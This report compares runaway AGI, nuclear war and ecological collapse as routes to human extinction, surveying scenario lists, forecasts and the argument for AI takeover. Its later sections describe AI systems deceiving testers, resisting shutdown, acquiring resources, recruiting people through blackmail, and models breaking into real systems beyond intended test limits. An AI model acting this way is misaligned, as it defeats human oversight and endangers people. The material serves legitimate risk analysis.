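# Runaway AGI, nuclear war and ecological collapse compared as routes to human extinction

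## The terms of the comparison

Human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could in principle cause it, but most researchers who study the subject think human activity is the greater danger. Three man-made routes recur in their work. People could build an artificial intelligence that they cannot direct or stop. States could fight a nuclear war and cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities darkens and cools the planet. Or human activity could cause ecological collapse, a breakdown of the climate, ecosystems or natural food production severe enough to undermine human societies.

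ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviewed the research on all three risks in *Extinction of the human species*. He found a strong case for preventing nuclear war and environmental damage because of the deaths they would cause, but thought it unclear whether either could plausibly cause human extinction. He linked AI to extinction more directly, while noting that many leading researchers consider that outcome highly unlikely.

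### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), lists strategy, scientific analysis and technological invention among those fields. Writers often do not distinguish between the two. ÓhÉigeartaigh, for instance, connects extinction most closely with loss of control over an "AGI" that already plans better than people do.

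The blurring comes partly from an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, AGI would not stay at human level for long.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the result of creating greater-than-human intelligence its usual name. He described a singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Such intelligence would drive change too fast and too deep for anyone to foresee what follows. Vinge thought that AI might produce a singularity, but that computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biological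 improvement of the brain might also do so. The word does not imply disaster, although he listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Rapid improvement and loss of control can occur separately. A system might improve very quickly and remain under its operators' control, while another might stop improving but be impossible to switch off because too many institutions had come to depend on it. In this report, runaway AGI means an AGI whose capability or power grows beyond what people can direct or stop.

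Growth in capability is not automatic either. Bostrom pointed out that the easiest improvements come first, so an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the control problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand, and a widening gap does not prove that control has failed. Whether a runaway system would do harm depends largely on misalignment, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its makers or users want.

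### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

In public debate, "the end of humanity" refers to at least three different outcomes. The mildest is global catastrophe, and its threshold varies from author to author. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. With eight billion people alive, the second proposal requires 800 million deaths, 80 times as many as the first.

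Forecasters need a more precise definition, because someone has to judge whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the institute, explained that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. "Global catastrophe" has essentially that meaning from here on. The time limit matters for ecological collapse, because a decline that killed a billion people evenly over fifty years would kill 100 million in any five-year period, or 1.25% of eight billion, and would never meet the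 definition.

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's definition covers both the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent loss of most of that life's chance of a desirable future. Sienicki and Sienicki list three forms: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last could happen without anyone dying. People might remain numerous, healthy and prosperous under machines whose decisions they could no longer revise.

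Extinction in the strict sense requires that no humans remain. The 2022 tournament also counted a fall below 5,000 people.

A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people within a year would be a global catastrophe by any definition, but it would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the tournament's extinction line of 5,000. To reach that line, the disaster would have to kill about 99.99994%.

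Whether the 800,000 survivors could sustain a population depends on their number and on whether they can reach one another. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) collects estimates of the smallest human population likely to sustain itself over many generations, which range from 150 to 40,000. The survivors would number twenty times the highest estimate, but people can only have children with people they can reach. If the 800,000 lived in 8,000 isolated groups of a hundred, every group would be smaller than even the lowest estimate. Whether the disaster became an existential catastrophe would then depend on what happened over the following centuries.

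AI complicates these definitions in a way that nuclear war and ecological collapse do not, because an AI that had killed everyone would itself be intelligent life, or something like it, that originated on Earth. On Bostrom's wording, this outcome would count as existential because of what the AI's future lacked. Baum and colleagues go further and treat engineered, non-biological beings that trace back to present-day people as a possible continuation of human civilization. Here, "successor" means any intelligent life or machinery that carries on after humans are gone. "Extinction" keeps its biological meaning whether or not there is a successor.

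### Scenarios and forecasts

Much of the writing on these outcomes consists of scenarios, which readers easily mistake for forecasts. A forecast attaches a probability to a stated event by a stated date. Scenario analysis works out several distinct, internally consistent futures without having to say which will happen. For example, in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described three futures without a singularity at length, while telling his audience that he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

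Climate projections combine the two methods. Bostrom cites a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which set out six scenarios for warming by the end of the century without efforts to limit it. The lowest gave a rise of 1.8°C (uncertainty range 1.1 to 2.9°C) and the highest 4.0°C (2.4 to 6.4°C). Each range is a forecast that depends on its scenario's assumptions and does not include the probability that those assumptions are true.

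Each step added to a scenario makes it easier to picture and criticise, but also less likely to happen as described. If a path to extinction has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole path is about 26%. A vivid account of one route is therefore weak evidence that the route is probable, though it can reveal a step that nobody had thought to question.

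Some writers conclude that planners should give up on prediction and rely on flexible institutions that learn from experience. Bostrom replied that learning from experience assumes that past lessons will apply to future cases, which is a prediction. He treated predictability as a matter of degree, so ruling out even one possible future is progress. What follows the singularity is harder to predict, because Vinge defined the singularity as an event whose aftermath humans cannot imagine. Forecasters can still estimate whether and when it will come, but they must rely mostly on scenarios for what happens afterwards.

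### Four families of futures

Bostrom sorted humanity's long-run possibilities into four families. In extinction, humanity dies out without meaningful continuation. In recurrent collapse, global civilization falls and rebuilds repeatedly, indefinitely. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level and stays there. In posthumanity, life is so different from ours that the old limits on human life no longer apply. Any one of Bostrom's markers is enough to qualify as posthumanity, and they include a population above a trillion and a life expectancy above 500 years. A singularity would bring about that condition rapidly, but humanity might also reach it slowly.

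He thought the two middle families, recurrent collapse and plateau, were unlikely to last. Recurrent collapse needs a mechanism that brings down every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone. If each cycle had even a 5% chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or through escape to something more stable, the pattern would have about an 8% chance of surviving fifty cycles. A plateau needs a reason why no society anywhere ever pushes technology further. Extinction is permanent, so it needs nothing to sustain it.

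Runaway AGI could lead to any of the four outcomes. It could kill everyone, or it could carry civilization into a posthuman condition, with or without humans. It could also wreck the systems people depend on and then fail, leaving survivors to rebuild and perhaps repeat the mistake. Or it could lead to a plateau, if the AI or whoever controlled it froze society in place. Bostrom suggested that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance could produce such a stasis.

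Nuclear war and ecological collapse lead to a narrower range of outcomes. Their most direct result is the collapse of civilization, which could be followed by recovery, further collapses or extinction. Bostrom discussed both under recurrent collapse and gave all-out war between Russia and the United States as an example of a catastrophe unlikely to end the species. Either could lead to posthumanity only if survivors recovered first.

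Survivors might farm for thousands of years without ever regaining industry, an outcome that matters a good deal for these two routes but fits Bostrom's scheme poorly. He would call it an existential disaster if it were permanent, but he found it hard to imagine a plausible collapse that people survived and could never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues treat the possibility separately, with one path for survivors who keep agriculture but lose industry and another for those who lose both.

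Because of this difference in reach, nuclear war and ecological collapse appear in accounts of the post-singularity future mostly as reasons why no singularity happens. Baum and colleagues think that transformative technology may well arrive eventually if humanity avoids catastrophe. The physicist Max Tegmark also includes humanity destroying itself by other means among the futures in which superintelligence never appears.

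Vinge's 2007 talk fits the pattern only in part. In it, the singularity fails to happen because nobody works out how to write the software. War and environmental stress are dangers in the resulting world, where a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff becomes "a very plausible civilization killer". Either way, an early enough war or collapse could close off the AGI route, at least for a time, so any comparison of the three routes' odds has to account for that dependence.

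### Four questions for every route

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to examine such different dangers on equal terms. It covers how a disaster starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. Prevention stops most dangers at the first stage, response stops most of the rest at the second, and the resilience of a species spread across the planet stops most of those that remain at the third. The probability of extinction from a given danger is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

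Under this formula, a danger that is more likely to cause a global catastrophe can be less likely to cause extinction. In an invented example, danger A has c = 0.2, g = 0.9 and e = 0.001, and danger B has c = 0.02, g = 0.5 and e = 0.2. A is 18 times as likely as B to cause a global catastrophe (18% against 1%), but B is 11 times as likely as A to cause extinction (0.2% against 0.018%). Much of the disagreement about the three routes is about e.

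According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, resilience fails if a disaster kills everybody or prevents a long-term recovery. The evidence for these two failures differs, so it helps to consider them separately and to ask four questions about every route.

The three routes differ in how they could start. A false alarm can set off a nuclear war by accident. Fossil fuels do their damage because billions of people burn them and no single country can stop the others. An AI might become dangerous in a way its makers did not foresee.

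A few people in a chain of command can launch a nuclear war, which leaves very little time to intervene, while environmental damage usually builds up more slowly. Baum and colleagues note that slow catastrophes give people longer to adapt, but that the conditions they create may also last longer.

Soot or heat can make land unable to feed survivors, but neither can seek out people who have found a refuge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put a hostile AI in a separate class because it could anticipate plans for survival and act against them.

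A civilization that has lost industry might recover after a thousand years, or it might die out much later from a danger that an advanced society would have averted easily. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent has to explain what would keep the survivors' descendants from rebuilding.

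## Where lists of possible futures put the three routes

People who list humanity's possible futures usually sort them first by what happens to AI, then by whether anyone survives. As a result, they tend to describe many ways AI could cause human extinction but group all other man-made causes into one entry.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vinge gave his 2007 talk in a Long Now Foundation lecture series on long-term thinking. A singularity would make such thinking impractical, so for the talk he supposed that it never came. In his scenario, programmers cannot make use of ever faster hardware, and their largest projects collapse. Customers then lose interest in more advanced chips, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails before it reaches any physical limit. Research on materials then stagnates, partly because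 researchers lack better computers. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

He drew three scenarios from it, one of which, "A Return to MADness", is named after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each side deters attack by being able to destroy the attacker in return. According to the foundation's summary of Vinge's talk, growing environmental stress, which a singularity might have cured, drives nations back into nuclear confrontation. They fight the war one "bad afternoon", and humanity returns to the Stone Age and then gradually dwindles to extinction.

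In this scenario some people survive the war, and humanity dies out in a slow decline afterwards. Vinge gave little reason why the survivors should dwindle instead of recovering. In "The Wheel of Time", which he thought the most probable of the three scenarios, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers, although he warned that the worst of these disasters could probably kill everyone on Earth. In "The Golden Age", the hopeful case, the population falls peacefully and settles at around three billion, and people enjoy a high standard of living for thousands of years.

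Vinge doubted the best-known claims that nuclear war would end the species, including those in the original nuclear winter study of the 1980s, but he worried about the uncertainty surrounding a war fought with every available weapon. He argued that military planners keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable, and that very able people then work to make greater destruction possible. He thought the public had forgotten how narrowly the world got through the years from 1970 to 1990, when states might have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision.

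Vinge compared the scenarios on a graph without a time axis. It plots the power of the largest single energy source people command against the size of the population, both on logarithmic scales. The curve begins with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, passes through a billion people and the one-megawatt steam engine, and reaches the 13-gigawatt power plants of his own day. Up to the steam engine, population grew at least 10,000-fold and power about 3,300-fold. After that, power grew 13,000-fold while population grew less than sevenfold, so the curve turns sharply upward. Vinge treated height on the graph as a rough guide to destructive potential. In the bad afternoon scenario, the curve runs back across the top because population collapses while the available power is still enormous. In the Wheel of Time scenario, the curve makes loops, and nobody knows how large they would be or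 how long each would last.

The talk barely treats runaway AGI as a danger. Vinge doubted that AIs would exterminate people, because he thought they would want to keep them as a backup intelligence that could work without massive computer networks. He answered "About four hours" when his host asked how long the dangerous period might last, when AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

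### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

Ten years later, Tegmark set out twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly defines each one for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. In the table, "uploads" are human minds copied into computers.

| Scenario | What happens | Humans at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Alive |
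| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Alive |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property, on a guaranteed income | Alive |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as far as it must to prevent a second superintelligence | Alive |
| Protector god | A hidden AI promotes happiness and lets people feel in control | Alive |
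| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions, for good or ill | Alive |
| Conquerors | An AI judges people a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and removes them | Gone, replaced by AI |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | Gone, replaced by AI |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who lament their fate | Some alive |
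| 1984 | A human surveillance state permanently blocks the path to superintelligence | Alive |
| Reversion | Society returns to a pre-technological life, in the style of the Amish | Alive |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct before anyone builds a superintelligence | Gone, replaced by nothing |

Three of Tegmark's twelve futures end without humans. Conquerors is the clearest case of runaway AGI. In it, the AI gets rid of people by a method they do not even understand, and Tegmark deliberately leaves that method unspecified. This is consistent with the idea of an opponent far cleverer than its victims, but it gives critics no specific method to check. They have to argue about what intelligence can achieve in general, whereas someone who doubts that a nuclear war could kill everyone can ask how much soot would rise and how much food would remain.

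In the "descendants" scenario, machines also replace humans, but gently, and people feel about them as parents feel about a gifted child. If humans had fewer and fewer children, the species could end without anyone dying early. The formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they treat extinction as the last stage of a global catastrophe.

Self-destruction differs from both because no successor takes over, and people disagree about whether that makes the outcome better or worse. Conn's definition gives the example of "nuclear and/or biotech mayhem fueled by climate crisis". Nuclear war and ecological collapse therefore share one of the twelve entries. As in Vinge's return to mutual destruction, climate adds to the pressures that lead to conflict, and people die from the weapons. Neither Vinge nor Tegmark described a future in which heat, hunger or the loss of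 ecosystems kills the last people directly.

The definition also requires the disaster to kill everyone. If a nuclear war left 100 million people alive, their descendants might still build a superintelligence, and the future would then belong under one of the other headings. Reversion comes closest to describing the survivors' lives in the meantime, but the Amish chose their way of life and the survivors would not have.

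### A longer list from an internet forum

Tegmark's scenarios partly inspired *60+ Possible Futures*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI risk. The writer, whom commenters call Bart, offered the list as a brainstorm and promised to add any suggestion that he thought had at least a 0.01% chance of happening and that did not overlap much with the others. With the additions, the list has 73 entries.

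Bart first divided his 73 futures by whether anyone builds AGI. He then sorted the 22 without AGI by why it never arrived, and the 51 with it by what happened to humanity afterwards. Nuclear war and climate change both fall under "Destruction by humanity", a single entry that also covers engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and narrow AI (systems without general intelligence). AGI kills everyone in eight entries. Giving every entry the same probability would put extinction with AGI at about 11% and man-made extinction without it at about 1.4%, but that gap would come entirely from how finely Bart divided each subject.

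"Humanity dies after AGI" is a wider category than the runaway AGI route, because some of the eight deadly entries do not involve a runaway system. In one, developers make an AGI that does what people want, and a malicious person uses it to destroy humanity. In another, many competing AGIs mostly ignore people and gradually use up the resources people need to live.

Bart also counts survival generously. He lists "Descendant AI" among the futures "in which we survive", though in it humanlike machines gradually replace the original humans, most of whom feel good about it. The scenario closely matches Tegmark's descendants, and it counts as extinction under the biological definition. Totals from the two lists therefore differ in whether they count the same event as survival or extinction.

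Nuclear war appears again under the heading "Distraction", where it disrupts research so badly that nobody develops AGI. In a related entry, a great catastrophe destroys most human knowledge, and the civilization that grows up afterwards never discovers computation. People survive in both entries, unlike in Tegmark's self-destruction scenario. Nuclear war can therefore lead to extinction, delay or a different history, depending on how many people remain.

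### A policy exercise that leaves out ecology

Governments can use scenarios to test whether a policy would hold up under several different futures. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for this purpose in *Advanced AI*, for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how few actors control the most advanced systems.

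The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, progress hits technical limits and AI settles into narrow but useful applications. This scenario ends either in a calm period of widely shared technology or in a wave of automated hacking. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate an economy full of capable software agents. In Diplomacy, governments begin to cooperate after serious incidents, while in Arms Race, the United States and China are rivals. In Takeoff, AI systems that improve themselves advance very quickly.

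To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape AI's development and reduced them to nine, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 (2⁹) combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

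Ecological collapse is missing from the stories. None of the centre's factors concerns climate or ecosystems, and the environment appears in the stories mainly through data centres' use of electricity. The omission is striking because the team used climate scientists' social and economic pathways as one of its models, and cited them as a reminder to consider "sustainability pressures".

The likely explanation is how the team chose its factors. It kept those that would change high-stakes decisions about governing AI, such as where to invest billions or which treaties to sign, and its scenarios end by 2032. A decline of ecosystems over many decades would change few AI policies in that time. The centre did not argue that ecological collapse was improbable, and it declined to attach likelihoods to any of its scenarios. It left out one combination, powerful freely downloadable models that nobody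 misuses on a large scale, because misuse was more relevant to its readers, and it stated that unlikelihood was not the reason.

Nuclear war plays a small part. The team considered whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by improving missile defences or disabling military sites, but treated this as a consequence of very advanced AI rather than one of its nine core factors. War between the two powers does occur in the stories, as in the ending Hot War, which includes an invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. In another ending, Loss of Control, AI systems try to consolidate power in 2031 and 2032.

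### The tree the lists share

With their different labels removed, the lists fit a tree with two main questions, whether anyone builds AGI and whether people survive.

- Nobody builds AGI.
  - People survive, because they ban AGI, cannot make it work or turn to other things. Vinge's Golden Age, Tegmark's 1984 and the centre's Plateau are examples.
  - People die out first. Nuclear war and ecological collapse go here, with Vinge's Return to MADness and Tegmark's self-destruction.
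- Somebody builds AGI.
  - People survive, either directing the AI, as in enslaved god, or living under its power, as in zookeeper.
  - People die out. Runaway AGI goes here, as in conquerors, together with AGI that somebody deliberately uses to kill everyone.

The fit is loose, partly because the writers use different events to make their first division between futures. Bart used the creation of AGI, Tegmark the creation of superintelligence, and Vinge the singularity. A world with AGI that never went far beyond human ability would therefore be in Bart's AGI group but not in Tegmark's superintelligence group.

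Herrington (2025), in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, drew an explicit tree of this kind, with catastrophe at the top. He first asked whether a disaster would leave humanity below its current technological level 100 years from now. If so, he classed the future as a "major catastrophe", whatever the cause, and gave nuclear war, climate change and engineered bioweapons as examples. The later questions, whether anyone built a superintelligence, whether it took over and whether it killed everyone, applied only to futures without such a disaster.

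His categories separate AI from other causes more sharply than they separate extinction from survival. Because he changed the order, the ending called "everyone dies" appears only on the branch where AI takes over. A nuclear war that killed every human would count as a major catastrophe, in the same category as one that sent the survivors back to medieval technology. "Everyone dies" also covers any population decline of more than 99.9%, so almost eight million people out of eight billion could still be alive.

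### Events that belong on several branches

If the branches of a tree of possible futures exclude one another and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%, so anyone who is confident of one branch has to accept low odds for the rest. Extinction works as a branch because nothing further can happen to humans afterwards. Most of the nuclear wars and ecological breakdowns that people have imagined don't work as branches, because they leave survivors.

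Suppose that a nuclear war in 2040 kills half of humanity, that the survivors rebuild, and that their grandchildren build an AGI which kills everyone. This future belongs with the conquerors if it is classified by its final state, but with nuclear war if it is classified by its first great disaster. A commenter on Herrington's post similarly objected that a major catastrophe is an event and not a trajectory, because the world could recover from it into one of the other states or decline into something worse. Herrington agreed that the category was an outlier, but defended it because he was describing conditions likely to dominate the next few centuries or so, not permanent ones. That answer works for his purpose, but a comparison of routes to extinction has to consider what happens to the survivors over a longer period.

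A second difficulty is that one route can cause another. Vinge and Tegmark both had environmental stress lead to war. Suppose that in ten futures a climate breakdown sets off a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened, and the war kills everyone. All ten count as nuclear war if sorted by the final weapon, or as ecological collapse if sorted by the original cause. Preventing either the breakdown or the war would have saved humanity in all ten, so 100% of the extinctions can fairly be attributed to each, and the two shares add up to 200%. Most of these lists in practice sort by the final weapon, which makes ecological collapse look less dangerous than it is.

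AI and war can also affect each other. According to the centre's account of its method, if China moved against Taiwan mainly to control chip production, it would probably do so as a last resort, for fear of falling behind in AI. Such a move could slow AI development by cutting off the supply of chips, but it could also intensify the race between the two powers. In Hot War the slowdown dominates, and the growth of computing power falls below its earlier trend. A tree that puts AI and war on separate branches cannot represent a future in which the race to build AGI causes a war that delays AGI.

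Catastrophes caused by simple errors are also hard to assign to one route. One commenter on *60+ Possible Futures* was less afraid of a malevolent superintelligence than of a powerful but stupid system that gained access to nuclear codes and caused a catastrophe through a coding mistake. That scenario involves nuclear weapons and a software fault, but no AGI. Another commenter suggested that the real future would combine several entries.

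Another approach is to list events instead of endings and allow several to occur in the same future. Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* does this for the period before AGI. He warned that the list was "a brainstorm, not a taxonomy". He and a colleague, Asya Bergal, added a button that generates a random future from probabilities the user chooses. Trying it persuaded him that his own probabilities were too high, because the futures it produced were too crazy. Combining events this way exposes a mistake that is hard to see when one considers each event alone, but one must still say how a war, for example, would change the chance of later events.

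The practical way to handle the three routes is to examine each stage of a disaster separately, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do. Vinge's bleak scenario then divides into environmental stress, nuclear war and a long decline, and each step needs its own evidence.

### Self-destruction before the singularity

Some sceptics accepted the range of possible futures but expected humanity to destroy itself first. Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, said that "the population will destroy itself before the technological singularity". In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he said he basically supported the idea of a singularity, though he had trouble seeing the specific steps by which exponential growth would take over.

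Most of the other doubters in that special report had technical reasons. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel after whom Moore's law is named, did not expect a singularity for a long time, if ever. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries, and Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who also studied the brain, argued that limits on matter, energy and time would prevent any runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge still expected a singularity by 2030, provided that humanity avoided "showstopping catastrophes". He accepted, like Bell, that war or collapse could come first, but did not share Bell's expectation that it would.

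By December 2026 the technical doubts were much weaker. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams has not happened, and the centre's Plateau scenario, in which agents still struggle with long and complex work, looks out of date a year and a half after its publication.

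Bell's prediction has fared differently because it never depended on AI being difficult. No nuclear war or ecological collapse has stopped the technology so far, and faster progress leaves less time for one to come first. Humanity could still destroy itself in the time that remains, and AI progress might even help cause this if governments went to war because they feared losing the AI race. In that case, Bell would have been right about the order of events.

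## How runaway AGI could end humanity

The usual argument that runaway AGI could end humanity has four steps. First, AI speeds up AI research until it produces a system far more capable than people. Second, the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Third, it gathers resources and resists correction, because both help with almost any goal. Fourth, people die, either because they are an obstacle or because the system diverts the land, energy or air they need to survive.

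A runaway AGI could take over, perhaps suddenly. People might instead lose their influence gradually, without any system seizing power, or they might destroy themselves with dangerous knowledge that an advanced AI had found for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks similarly, into misalignment, systemic risk and misuse. Most of the debate has been about takeover, where the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the last.

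### AI that speeds up AI research

In Good's intelligence explosion, AI helps to build better AI, and progress runs away only if research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to build and that each generation makes research 25% faster. If later generations are no harder to build, each takes 80% as long as the one before, and ten generations take about 54 months instead of 120. If each generation also needs 25% more work than the last, the two effects cancel and each still takes 12 months.

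AI has already begun to speed up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. They now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest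 had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Faster research is not dangerous in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

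METR also measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued for another year, the longest time horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

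METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon is measured mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Task lengths are based on how long a skilled newcomer would take, such as a freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project. Models do worse on messier work, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

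AI models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

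This weakness could slow the feedback, because choosing a research direction takes judgement. It matters even more for takeover, because an AI that tried to overpower humanity would face a long, messy problem with no automatic way to check its work, while people tried to stop it. However, capabilities are rising so quickly that the present gap is a poor guide to how AI will perform in a few years.

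### Goals that nobody intended

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traced misalignment partly to how developers train AI. They search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but do not directly control or understand the objectives that produce the score. If a company rewards a system whenever customer complaints fall, the system might learn to fix the causes of complaints or to make complaining difficult. Both would earn the same reward in training, and the difference might show only when the system had more freedom to act.

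A machine could harm people with no motive beyond the task it is pursuing. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish catastrophic behaviour from malevolent intention. They list badly specified objectives, unexpected generalization and unsafe incentives within organisations among the possible causes of such behaviour.

Carlsmith argues against counting on a sufficiently intelligent system to recognise that harming people is wrong. He gives the example of a program built to play a version of chess in which the aim is to lose. The program would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it came to understand what people usually want from chess. He allows that advanced systems might converge on cooperative goals for other reasons, but thinks it unwise to depend on this when the systems are much more powerful than people.

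The inference from imperfect goals to dangerous ones is weaker. A system with imperfect goals can still be safe if it avoids harmful power-seeking in the situations it actually meets, and its developers have some control over those situations. Carlsmith thought that penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release.

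A system could defeat those tests through deception, but only if it cared about what happened after its release, expected to gain enough from being released, and escaped detection. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the argument also requires that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. A system that could not tell the difference could not reliably save its bad behaviour for later.

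In 2026, AI systems went well beyond what their developers had intended. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. METR investigated how AI agents behaved in a separate hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

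The Claude incidents support the claim that an AI can do harm without hostility, since testers had asked the models to attack systems and the models continued past the intended limits. They also show that developers can misjudge what a model can reach. They are weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because the models were not pursuing a long-term plan of their own and Anthropic did not find them hiding what they had done. The incidents also do not show whether an AI could kill people on a global scale, let alone reach every survivor.

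### Resources and resistance to correction

Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any purpose, and a system cannot complete a task after somebody switches it off. AIs with quite different goals might therefore take the same first steps, acquiring resources and preventing people from shutting them down or changing them. Philosophers call such aims instrumental, because they serve other goals. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this tendency depends on the system and its constraints. A system that only ever worked on short tasks, for example, would have little use for power that took years to build up.

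An AI without a body could still act through people. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail as ways it could get people to work for it, and notes that some people already do illegal work for money. An AI could also spread political confusion, fund sympathetic groups or coordinate many copies of itself more closely than any human organisation can coordinate its members. Physical work would still slow it down, because new technology often needs laboratories, materials and experiments that take time, however quickly a machine thinks.

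The need for physical work would give people time to react. Carlsmith did not think power-seeking AI was certain to succeed, and expected early failures to lead to recalls, laws or even worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and societies have held back from human cloning despite its scientific interest. The incidents of 2026 could prompt similar restraint if developers and governments treat them as warnings.

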